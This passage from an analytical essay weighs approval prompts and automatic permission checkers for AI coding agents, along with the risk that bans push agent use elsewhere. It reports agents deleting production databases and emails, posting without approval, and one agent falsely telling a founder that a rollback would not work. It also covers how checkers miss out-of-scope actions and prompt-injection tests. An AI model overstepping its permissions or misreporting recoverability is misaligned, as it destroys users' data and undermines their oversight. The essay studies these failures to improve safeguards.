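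Volunteers who meet a bad request every few minutes have reason to expect another. The table suggests that the higher figures would be hard to maintain in an office where nothing has gone wrong for a month. It can't prove that the rate falls when bad requests are rarer, because the experiments differ in many other ways, including the participants and the wording of the prompts.

### How auto mode decides

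As Anthropic describes it, an action in auto mode passes through up to three checks:

1. Fixed rules immediately allow actions that can do little harm, such as reading and searching files or editing files inside the project folder. The user's own narrow allow rules also apply here.
2. A fast filter handles everything else, including shell commands and web requests. The reviewing model gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
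3. If the filter flags an action, the model considers it again and reasons step by step before making the final decision.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the model to approve an action it should block.

A checker can block a harmless action (a false positive) or allow a dangerous one (a false negative). Anthropic published figures for both errors in March 2026. In a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5%, and adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%, or about 40 actions. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, adding the slower check raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine actions. With so few cases, the complete system's true miss rate could plausibly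 be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request) without intending the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and that it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The experiments suggest that few people review that carefully for long.

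OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called auto-review, in which a model instead of a person reviews the agent's requests to act outside its sandbox. The feature doesn't expand what the agent may do (OpenAI's *Auto-review*). In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven, and in three of the denied cases the agent stopped to ask a person. Under manual approval, a person would have had to review all 720.

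The sandbox reduced the number of approval requests more than the reviewing model did. Many products do not take advantage of this. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most of the 15 systems it covers that ask for approval during a task ask about single commands or calls.

### What happens in real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in ordinary use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity.

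This evidence comes from real work, but users chose their own mode, and their choice probably depended on the task. Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production. If many people switch to manual approval for such work, as Chad Kunsman does at Gusto, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual approval prevents just as many. Both percentages are also shares of the sessions that Anthropic's systems flagged for review, not of all sessions, so the way those systems select sessions could distort the comparison. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives the agent more opportunities to do damage and would make auto mode look worse.

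Comparing the same users on the same kind of task in each mode would be more convincing. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the flagged sessions are reasonable evidence that auto mode does not greatly increase accidents, but poor evidence that it more than halves them.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against a GPT-5.6 Sol agent using Codex's auto-review. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models in bypass mode, which has no checker, so auto mode can have contributed very little to their resistance.

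### When the checker doesn't know the rule

A November 2026 study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, seems to contradict Anthropic's results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and compared each decision by the automatic checkers with an answer key. The checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of authorised actions. No product's checker blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

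In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*. The results probably differ because the tests measured different abilities. Anthropic's testers saw commands that were obviously dangerous. Yang and colleagues used deliberately ambiguous requests. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files it may delete. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

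It is a little harsh to count all of these as errors of judgement, because a checker cannot apply a rule it has not been given. But people often make requests like this, and a colleague whose files disappear is harmed even if the instructions were vague. Stronger models did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to help in Claude Code, but only because it refused every time to answer the slower check. The product treats a refusal as a block, so many legitimate actions were blocked too.

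The researchers then added a sentence or two to each request that stated its scope, for example that the agent may delete only files that belong to the user and to a particular project. They had the checkers review the same recorded actions again, with and without these statements.

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With the scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With the scope stated |
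|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The baselines differ from the original results because the checkers sometimes make different decisions about the same action. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions during the tasks and 16 of the same 24 in this comparison.

Stating the scope helped even more when the agents repeated the tasks from the beginning. In 384 runs, no agent attempted an out-of-scope action, so the checkers had nothing to catch. Claude Code left everything in the correct state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. Yang and colleagues wrote the scope statements from the answer key, so the statements were always complete and correct. Real users would forget some rules, and a firm would have to keep its own list up to date.

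The study did not have people judge the same actions, so it cannot show whether human approval would have worked better. Users might have an advantage because they usually know which files are theirs. But this helps only if the prompt shows whose files the agent is about to delete, and many prompts don't.

Michael and Roesner also compared the commercial agents with 21 research proposals for permission systems. They found that users of the commercial products tend to have to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they can neither inspect nor control. In Codex, for example, auto-review covered every tool in a session or none. Firms can partly avoid this choice, as Evan Magnussen did at Garner Health by configuring auto mode not to approve emails. The research proposals offer more ways to state a policy precisely, but none combines low user effort, formally defined rules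 and enforcement that does not depend on a model's judgement.

### When a strict approval rule is worth the delay

Let *d* be the chance that an action is dangerous, *c* the chance that the approver stops a dangerous action, and *L* the loss such an action would cause. An approval prompt prevents an expected loss of *d* × *c* × *L*, and it is worthwhile if this outweighs the time it takes and the delay it causes.

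Suppose each prompt uses 50 cents' worth of a developer's time. In the earlier example, one migration in a thousand wiped the live database, costing the firm $3 million or the hobbyist $300. If an approver stops 13.6% of such accidents, each prompt prevents an expected loss of $408 for the firm and 4 cents for the hobbyist. Even a very inattentive approver is worth having for the firm's production migrations. But if one test run in 100,000 does $1,000 of damage, asking about each run prevents an expected loss of only about a tenth of a cent.

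A strict rule that covers both kinds of action also makes approval of the migration less effective. If the rates from Anthropic's experiment carry over, an approver who sees the migration request early in the day prevents an expected loss of $510, while one who has already answered 50 prompts about tests prevents only $150. The routine prompts would then raise the firm's expected loss by $360, and they would also take time to answer.

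A strict approval rule is most likely to lower risk if it covers a few actions whose damage would be large and hard to undo, and if the prompt shows their consequences to someone who knows what the agent should leave alone. This is consistent with OpenAI's stated principle for its own engineers, that everyday low-risk actions should be frictionless and "higher-risk actions should stop for review" (*Running Codex safely*). An automatic checker can screen the higher-risk actions first, since it doesn't tire, but the person should not rely on it to catch violations of unwritten rules.

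Asking for approval mostly slows work if the agent is confined to a sandbox that holds nothing valuable, or if its actions are easy to reverse. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them, and asks in advance only about actions that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without it, with fewer interruptions. Reviewing a finished set of changes is also closer to judging a plan than to approving single actions, and people seem more willing to reject plans. Nobody has tested whether they spot danger better that way.

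A strict approval rule can also reduce a firm's accidents without anyone refusing a request. If waiting for approval doubles the time each task takes, agents finish half as many tasks and have about half as many accidents, even though each task is as dangerous as before. A security team that counts accidents per month would see a clear improvement. It would have to count accidents per completed task to find out whether the approvers are preventing any.

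## Do limits prevent accidents or move them elsewhere?

Even a firm that counts accidents per completed task sees only the tasks that its approved agents carry out. If a strict rule leads an employee to do the same work with a private agent at home, the firm's figures improve whether or not that agent then deletes something. The argument that limits merely move accidents has four steps:

1. Firms restrict what agents may do.
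2. Because of the restrictions, some people use agents where the restrictions don't apply.
3. Safeguards are weaker in those places.
4. The accidents that the restrictions seem to prevent therefore happen there instead.

Step 2 is the hardest to establish because it makes a causal claim. Many individuals and small firms would use agents regardless of what large firms did, so their accidents count as moved only if a restriction elsewhere caused the work to shift to them.

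The consequences also depend on where the work goes. An employee who can't use an agent freely at work may try one on a personal project. A small firm with few rules may take on work that a stricter competitor does slowly. An employee may also use a forbidden agent on the employer's data, which puts the employer's assets at risk without its safeguards.

### How much work has to move

Suppose a firm forbids *N* tasks that employees would otherwise have given to an approved agent, and a share *s* of them goes to an agent somewhere else. The approved agent has an accident with probability *p* per task, at an average cost of *L*. Elsewhere the probability is *p*′ and the average cost is *L*′. The ban prevents expected losses of *NpL* and causes new ones of *Nsp*′*L*′, so it lowers total losses only if

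*s* < *pL* / (*p*′*L*′).

It lowers the number of accidents only if *s* < *p*/*p*′.

Suppose the approved agent has an accident in one of every 10,000 tasks, and agents elsewhere have one in every 1,000. As in the earlier migration example, a serious accident costs the firm $3 million and a hobbyist $300. It costs a small firm $60,000.

| Where the agent does the task | Cost of an accident | Expected loss per task | Share of tasks that must move there for the ban to raise total losses |
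|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm, approved agent | $3 million | $300 | Not applicable |
| Individual's own project | $300 | $0.30 | Even 100% would not |
| Small firm | $60,000 | $60 | Even 100% would not |
| Large firm, unapproved agent | $3 million | $3,000 | More than 10% |

In this example, a ban that sent every task to hobbyists would cause ten times as many accidents but still reduce losses by 99.9%. If only one task in five moved to unapproved use inside the firm, however, expected losses would double. The claim that limits move accidents elsewhere is therefore a serious objection mainly when tasks move to unapproved use.

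### OpenClaw at home and at work

OpenClaw, a free and open-source personal agent, is the best-known recent example of an agent that spread outside firms' control. Peter Steinberger, a software developer, released the first version in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, and it went viral in January 2026, according to Kaspersky's *OpenClaw threats*. By May, more than 360,000 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked) it. That made it the sixth most-starred project on the site, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Many of these users may never have installed it, though.

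OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and takes commands through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Users give it access to their email, calendar, browser and files, and it can run any command on the machine. It can also rewrite its own code and install skills, which are add-ons that anyone may publish. Ben Seri of the security company Zafran explained its appeal in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026): "The only rule is that it has no rules."

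OpenClaw's safeguards were weak. Kaspersky found that it stored passwords and access keys in plain text and did not require a login by default. Steinberger designed it to run locally, but many owners connected it to the public internet, some by mistake. *ASTELD* (2026) cites checks in late March that found about 500,000 copies reachable from the internet, including more than 15,000 that an outsider could take over through known flaws. This supports step 3 of the argument, although a vulnerable copy is not in itself an accident.

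In February, OpenClaw began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI safety, in bulk, and Yue could not stop it from a phone. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes Yue's account of having to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". Yue had told the agent to wait for approval, but this instruction existed only in their conversation. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), Yue believed that the agent lost the instruction when it summarised the long conversation to save space. A deny rule in the software's settings would have survived the summary.

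Firms worried about what OpenClaw could reach from a work laptop, where it acts with the employee's own access. American Banker's *OpenClaw AI creates shadow IT risks for banks* describes how staff can connect it to the company's Slack channels, ticketing system and cloud accounts. Hills reports in *Meta and Other Tech Firms Restrict OpenClaw Use Amid Mounting Security Fears* that a Meta executive, speaking anonymously to Wired in February, described warning a team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. The executive feared a privacy breach in an otherwise secure environment. Hills describes one executive's instruction to one team, although Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta bans OpenClaw over security fears* presents it as a company ban. The smaller technology companies Valere and Massive also barred OpenClaw from work machines.

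Some firms tried OpenClaw on isolated computers instead. Kaspersky recommends a separate network, short-lived credentials, a new account for each test and made-up data that resembles real data. This is a sensible way to find out how the software behaves, but an isolated agent can't read an employee's inbox. An employee who wanted help with a full inbox therefore has as much reason as before to install OpenClaw at home.

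Kaspersky argues that bans move the risk to employees' personal devices. Employees can install the banned agent on these devices, which often hold saved logins for work email or settings for connecting to the company's network. An attacker who takes over the agent can use those logins and settings, and the firm would struggle to detect it through its monitoring. This is plausible, but Kaspersky sells security products and gives no figures for how often it happens.

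Nobody seems to have published a measurement of OpenClaw use at a firm before and after a ban. The closest figure comes from Token Security, which in February saw OpenClaw or a variant running on employee devices in up to 22% of the customer environments it monitored. A company of 10,000 people would count even if only one laptop ran the software. The figure also doesn't show whether those companies had banned OpenClaw, and it leaves out home computers, where people would use it after a ban.

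OpenClaw was already popular with individuals in January, and firms restricted it when employees began bringing it to work. This timing is evidence against the idea that firms' bans drove people to it. A ban may have led some of those employees to go back to using it at home, but most hobbyists were already using it there, and most of their accidents were already happening there.

Accidents at home may even be useful. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Goldman it was good that hobbyists were trying OpenClaw first, since "We will learn a lot about the ecosystem" before large companies use such agents. That learning depends on hobbyists sharing what goes wrong, and some do. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) draws on 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security, in which the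 researchers found 543 suggestions for using it more safely. Users who write such posts are probably more careful than most.

### Meta's accident with an approved agent

In March 2026, Meta had a serious accident with an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw. A software engineer used the agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had asked on an internal forum. According to internal documents seen by The Information, the agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

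An employee at Meta followed wrong advice from an AI agent. As a result, engineers without authorisation could reach sensitive company and user data for almost two hours. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

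Meta blamed human error. According to Futurism, a spokesperson said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", and that the employee knew the answer came from a bot. Meta is partly right, because the post exposed no data until a person acted on it, but posting was itself an action that nobody had authorised. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that an employee also told The Information that other security problems had made the incident worse.

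Three different permissions could have interrupted this chain of events:

- **Approval before posting.** The engineer would have seen the answer first and might have kept it private. But someone who asks an agent to analyse a problem may not be able to tell that its analysis is wrong, and a forum post looks harmless. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved commands that were far more obviously dangerous.
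- **No permission to post at all.** The agent could then have answered only the engineer. This would have prevented the unrequested post, although the engineer could still have copied the answer into the forum.
- **A second person's approval for any change that affects who can see the data.** This would have given Meta a chance to catch the error whether the advice came from an agent, a chatbot or a colleague.

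The last of these is the most reliable, and it limits employees instead of agents. Meta could have restricted the agent much more tightly and still not protected the data from the next piece of bad advice.

In February, at least one Meta executive was keeping OpenClaw off work laptops. A month later, a similar tool that Meta had approved caused an accident inside the company. The accident shows that a ban on one product leaves the same risk in place if the approved alternative works in a similar way. It also counts against the argument that firms' limits push accidents out of the firm, but doesn't refute it, because a firm can have accidents of its own while also pushing others elsewhere.

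### Losses at two small companies and at Amazon

The argument also depends on small firms having weaker safeguards than large ones. Two accidents at small companies and one at Amazon support this somewhat, but less than one might expect.

| Accident | What the agent had permission to reach | Damage | Recovery | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr, using Replit, July 2025 | The live database, with only a written instruction not to change it | Deleted the database | The founder restored it with Replit's rollback feature | The founder, in time and worry |
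| PocketOS, April 2026 | Everything in the company's hosting account, through a stray token | Deleted the live database and made its backups unavailable | A three-month-old copy at first; the hosting company later recovered everything | PocketOS and the car rental businesses that use its software |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Whatever the engineer could reach | Interrupted a cost-tracking service for 13 hours in one region | Amazon restored the service | Amazon and the service's users in that region |

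Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs software. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, but the agent could still write to the live database and deleted it. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway (Fortune, 2025). The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covers databases, so Lemkin might have lost the data for good if he had believed the agent. Replit later began separating test databases from live ones automatically and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

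At PocketOS, an AI agent used a token from an unrelated file to delete the production database. Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could delete data. The company was using an expensive model, Claude Opus 4.6, and had given it explicit safety rules. On Saturday, the day after the deletion, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

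Crane wrote that tokens from Railway, the company that hosted the database, could not be restricted. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Both accounts imply that a busy founder would probably end up with a broad token. Railway keeps disaster backups of its customers' data at another site and used them to recover everything. It now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested by software, as it already did for deletions that a person made on its website.

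Amazon disputes that an agent caused its outage. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*). Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and the change did not need the second person's approval that Amazon would normally require.

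Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said no customer had contacted it about the outage. Amazon told CRN that Kiro asks for authorisation by default (*AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). The Financial Times had also described a second outage involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that the second outage affected AWS "entirely false".

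The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. An engineer had broader access than Amazon intended, and the agent inherited it and chose a drastic repair. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script could have done the same damage with that access. But the likelihood of an accident also depends on who or what uses the access, and an agent may try a repair that the engineer would not have considered. Amazon responded by requiring a colleague's review before anyone gets access to production.

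Amazon and PocketOS made much the same mistake: each let an agent use credentials that gave it far more access than its task required. Amazon's size did not prevent this, though it may have helped to contain the damage, since the outage affected one minor service. Amazon was also promoting AI use as well as restricting it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that its leadership had set a target for 80% of staff to use AI tools every week. So even step 1 of the argument does not hold equally well for all large firms.

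A small firm with no security department can also recover from a deletion if its hosting provider keeps copies that the agent can't reach. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares the Replit and PocketOS deletions with the loss of Alexey Grigorev's course records. In all three cases, instructions failed to stop the agent, but the data survived somewhere it couldn't reach. Grigorev got his back after a day, from a copy that Amazon's support team held.

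Backups don't help with leaks, however, and the data may be recovered too late. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. The rental businesses had to serve their customers without the data, regardless of who is liable.

None of this shows that accidents moved to small firms. Lemkin and Crane were building their own products, and there is no sign that they took on work a large company had refused to give to an agent. They would have used agents even if every bank had banned them. Strict firms may lose their keenest AI users to looser ones. A participant in one interview study, *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), refused to work for a company that does not use generative AI. One remark can't show how often people choose employers this way, or whether those who do have more accidents in their next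 job.

### Unapproved use inside large firms

Unapproved use is much better documented. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts on company devices (as reported in Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). Unapproved AI use was the third most common non-malicious insider action that Verizon detected, and its share had quadrupled in a year. People submitted source code to outside AI models more often than any other material.

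Some employers let staff use whatever they like, so using a non-corporate account doesn't always break a rule. The best figure for rule-breaking itself comes from a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide, cited in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. The true share of rule-breakers could be higher, because people who hide their AI use from an employer may also hide it from a survey. But the 44% includes people who broke a rule while using an approved tool, for example by pasting in a confidential document.

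These figures cover all kinds of AI tools, and most of the use is probably of chatbots. An employee who pastes source code into a private chatbot may leak that code, but an agent with the employee's login can delete the company's database, which the chatbot can't do. Token Security's 22% is one of the few figures specifically about unapproved agents, and it has all the weaknesses described above.

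Unapproved AI was involved in 43% of security incidents in IBM's latest study of data breaches, more than double the share a year earlier, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But the study can't show that unapproved AI makes breaches more likely, because all 602 organisations in it had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026), which leaves no unaffected firms for comparison. If employees at nearly every company now use some unapproved AI, it will turn up in many investigations even where it did no harm. IBM also sells products for controlling AI, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

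The same study casts doubt on step 2. More than two-thirds of the organisations had no process for limiting unapproved AI. Much unapproved use therefore seems to occur at firms that do little to prevent it, where strict rules are unlikely to be the cause. Employees there may prefer a familiar tool or have no official one.

The interview study mentioned above, which covered blind and low-vision software professionals, found that some people evade bans. Eight participants worked at companies that disallowed generative AI, and some of those eight admitted using it secretly. Participants described a choice between giving up a large gain in productivity and risking their jobs. One person to whom other employees sometimes report had "turned a blind eye" and expected to do so again. People who depend on AI to work around inaccessible software have an unusually strong reason to break a ban, so a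 smaller share of other employees probably does so.

A useful approved tool should reduce evasion. Kaspersky advises firms to offer one, and Gusto adopted auto mode to keep its engineers out of bypass mode. An approved alternative lowers *s* in the formula, but it also brings back some of the risk that a ban would have removed. Meta's in-house agent was such an alternative, and it had an accident, but Meta learned of it, ended the exposure within two hours and could change the agent afterwards. Meta could have done none of this for an agent it didn't know about on an employee's home computer.

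### What incident lists leave out

Public lists of accidents may help show whether accidents are moving elsewhere. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving agents. It lists 77 incidents without an attacker for January to October 2026, compared with 13 for the whole of 2025. Incidents with an attacker increased much less, from 50 to 59. Common causes included agents going beyond their task (27 incidents), agents being able to take high-impact actions without the confirmation or limit a person would have faced (27), and agents acting on the wrong system, file or recipient (25).

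The catalogue counts accidents but not how much people used agents, so the rise doesn't show that agents became more dangerous. If people used agents six times as much in 2026, the accident rate hardly changed. Growth of that size is quite possible, since Claude Code's users doubled between January and mid-February alone. For the same reason, a list with more accidents at small firms than at large ones would not show that small firms are less safe. A count can also mix accidents with demonstrations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), another such list, separates events in which somebody suffered harm from those that only showed harm was possible.

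Small firms are probably also more willing than large ones to publish their accidents. Lemkin and Crane announced their own losses on social media, and Crane asked reporters to get in touch. The accidents at Meta and Amazon became public because journalists obtained internal documents or spoke to insiders. Four cases are weak evidence, but the pattern is unsurprising, because a founder who needs a vendor's help gains from publicity and a large company usually doesn't.

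*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the steps between an accident and a public database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The report must then be found and judged relevant to the database. Biases at these steps multiply. Suppose large firms and founders have the same number of accidents, but a large firm's accident is half as likely to be blamed on AI and, once blamed on AI, half as likely to reach a reporter. The database will then contain a quarter as many accidents from large firms as from founders. Amazon's insistence that its outage was "not AI" shows how an accident can go unlisted because it isn't attributed to AI.

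It is hard to prove that firms hide accidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies listed in the United States told their investors. When a company did not disclose a risk that had led to an incident, the researchers couldn't tell whether the incident had cost nothing or the company had kept quiet about the cost. They could also study only publicly known incidents, so any accident a firm had completely concealed would be missing.

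Large firms' accidents may also be rarer but bigger, which makes a simple count misleading. In the earlier example, one accident at the large firm costs as much as 10,000 hobbyist accidents. If a ban prevented one accident at the large firm but caused 100 among hobbyists, the count would rise from 1 to 100 even though losses would fall from $3 million to $30,000.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public incident databases lack activity logs and details of the system and its tools. Without these, even a complete list of accidents would not show whether an agent was in bypass mode, had a borrowed login or ran on a machine where the employer had forbidden it. Firms may have this information about their own accidents, but they usually don't publish it.

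### Figures that would decide the matter

To use the formula for total losses, researchers would need to measure the share of forbidden work that moves, and the accident rate and average loss in each place.

Calculating accident rates for agents requires a measure of use, which is missing. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives examples from other fields. It divides driverless car incidents by the miles that companies report to California's motor vehicle department. Deepfakes have no official count, so it estimates their use from the GitHub stars of the main software projects. Stars would be a poor measure for OpenClaw because they don't show how much each person uses it. Vendors could provide a better measure by publishing the number of agent sessions by account type and permission mode. Researchers could then ask a random sample of users from each group whether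 an agent had destroyed or leaked anything in the past year, and how much harm it did. The survey would include accidents that never made the news.

The share of work that moves elsewhere is harder to measure. Because firms restricted OpenClaw on different days, a company that monitors many firms' computers, as Token Security does, could compare firms that banned it early with similar firms that banned it later or not at all. This would show how much its use on work machines fell. Finding out how much of that use moved to personal devices would require asking employees, many of whom would not want to admit it.

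Survey researchers have a way around this problem. They ask employees whether they have used a forbidden agent for work, and each employee secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't reveal whether that person used one. If 60% answer "yes", about 50 percentage points come from the coin and the other 10 come from the half who told the truth, so about 20% of employees have used a forbidden agent. Running the survey before and after a ban would show whether the ban had increased that share.

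A firm could then judge whether its own ban reduces losses. In the earlier example, 1,000 tasks with an approved agent carry an expected loss of $300,000. If a ban moves 3% of them to unapproved agents with access to the firm's data, the expected loss falls to $90,000. If it moves 20%, the expected loss rises to $600,000, and the firm would do better to allow the tasks.

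## Do limits distort what people believe agents can do?

Before deciding whether to allow those 1,000 tasks, a firm must also estimate how much useful work an agent would do on them. Employees who have used agents only under tight limits may guess too low, and the firm will then forbid useful work. Power users may guess too high, because they often try agents on tasks with few obstacles, where a failure wastes only an evening. A firm that relies on their estimates may pay for work that its agents can't finish.

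### Two opposite claims

For limits to make people underrate agents, some people must know agents only from a workplace that restricts them, the agents must achieve visibly less there, and those people must blame the agents rather than the restrictions.

Users can sometimes tell that a limit, rather than a lack of ability, has stopped an agent. For example, an agent that lacks a password often asks for one. Limits probably mislead people more by discouraging them from trying agents on some tasks than by making agents look incapable. If an agent stops at its first permission prompt when nobody is there to respond, people won't give it overnight jobs, so they won't find out whether it could do them without that limit.

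Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI work at OpenAI and Tesla, argues that most people underrate agents. He told an interviewer that he had hardly typed a line of code since December, when he began leaving 80% of his coding to agents, and that he didn't think "a normal person actually realizes" this had happened (Fortune (2026)). In Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026), he blames this on many people judging AI by a single session with the free version of ChatGPT, rather than on employers' limits.

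The programmer Steve Yegge comes closer to blaming the workplace. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he argued that a hiring freeze had kept out people who could have told Google's engineers how far behind they were. Yegge may have misjudged the company from outside, since a reply on Google's behalf said over 40,000 of the company's software engineers used agentic coding every week.

The opposite claim is that power users try agents on unusually favourable tasks and wrongly expect them to do as well on ordinary ones. The newsletter Latent Space told its readers to be "far, far more unreasonable" in what they expect of agents such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One of its examples was a private copy of a website for comparing AI models, a new project with no customers, colleagues or old code to accommodate.

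In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport acknowledges that tools like Claude Code "can feel like magic" but thinks handing them all the coding is unsustainable. He mentions unreliable results, rising computing costs, and junior developers who never learn to design complex systems. A weekend project would reveal few of these problems.

### Five hours and 42 minutes

Anthropic has made the most detailed argument for a deployment overhang, meaning that people let agents do less than the agents could. It based the argument on two of its own measurements, which showed that the longest turns in Claude Code kept getting longer and that its employees intervened less often. It then contrasted these results with a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

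| | METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's measurement in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | Nearly 5 hours | About 42 minutes |
| What the time refers to | How long a skilled person would need for the task | How long the agent ran before it stopped |
| Which case | A task on which the model succeeds half the time | The length that one turn in a thousand exceeds |
| Kind of work | Self-contained tasks that software can score | Whatever users asked for |
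| Role of people | Nobody helps or interrupts | Users answer questions and interrupt |

METR's figure measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent works on it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. The longest turns in Claude Code could therefore already be about as demanding as the tasks in METR's estimate, and the apparent sevenfold gap between how long agents run and how long they could run would disappear.

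Short turns also don't prove that users are holding an agent back, since many jobs are short. If the agent asks a question during a long job, the answer starts a new turn, so a five-hour job can consist of several short turns. And few people would leave an agent alone for a whole afternoon with a job it fails half the time.

Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, and says in a footnote that it does not try to reason across them. Yet it concludes in the main text that together they suggest models get less latitude than they can handle. The comparison can't support that conclusion, so the argument has to rely on Anthropic's own data.

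Anthropic points out that the longest turns grew steadily, whereas they should have jumped with each new model if only ability mattered. This argument is weaker if people switch to new models gradually. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* that developers at one software company took up each new model over months. Sudden improvements in ability could then produce a smooth rise in turn length.

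From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People who intervened less did not get worse results. However, Anthropic released several new models in that period, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Better models would raise the success rate and reduce the need to intervene even if employees had already been making full use of the old ones.

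The most direct evidence is Anthropic's list of reasons why Claude stopped work of its own accord, drawn from 500,000 completed turns. In 12% of cases Claude needed credentials or access that it lacked, and in 11% it wanted approval before acting. Wider permissions might have prevented these stops. In another 35% Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% the request was vague or incomplete. Changing a setting can't remove these stops, because Claude needed to know what the user wanted. Limits on access and approval therefore account for about a quarter of the times Claude chose to stop, not counting any permission prompts that the software imposed.

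So there is probably some deployment overhang, but Anthropic's figures don't show how large it is.

### METR's newer estimates

Claude Opus 4.5 is a year old, and METR's estimates of AI models' 50% time horizons have risen a great deal since its release. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. METR later warned that any estimate above 16 hours from that set of tasks was unreliable.

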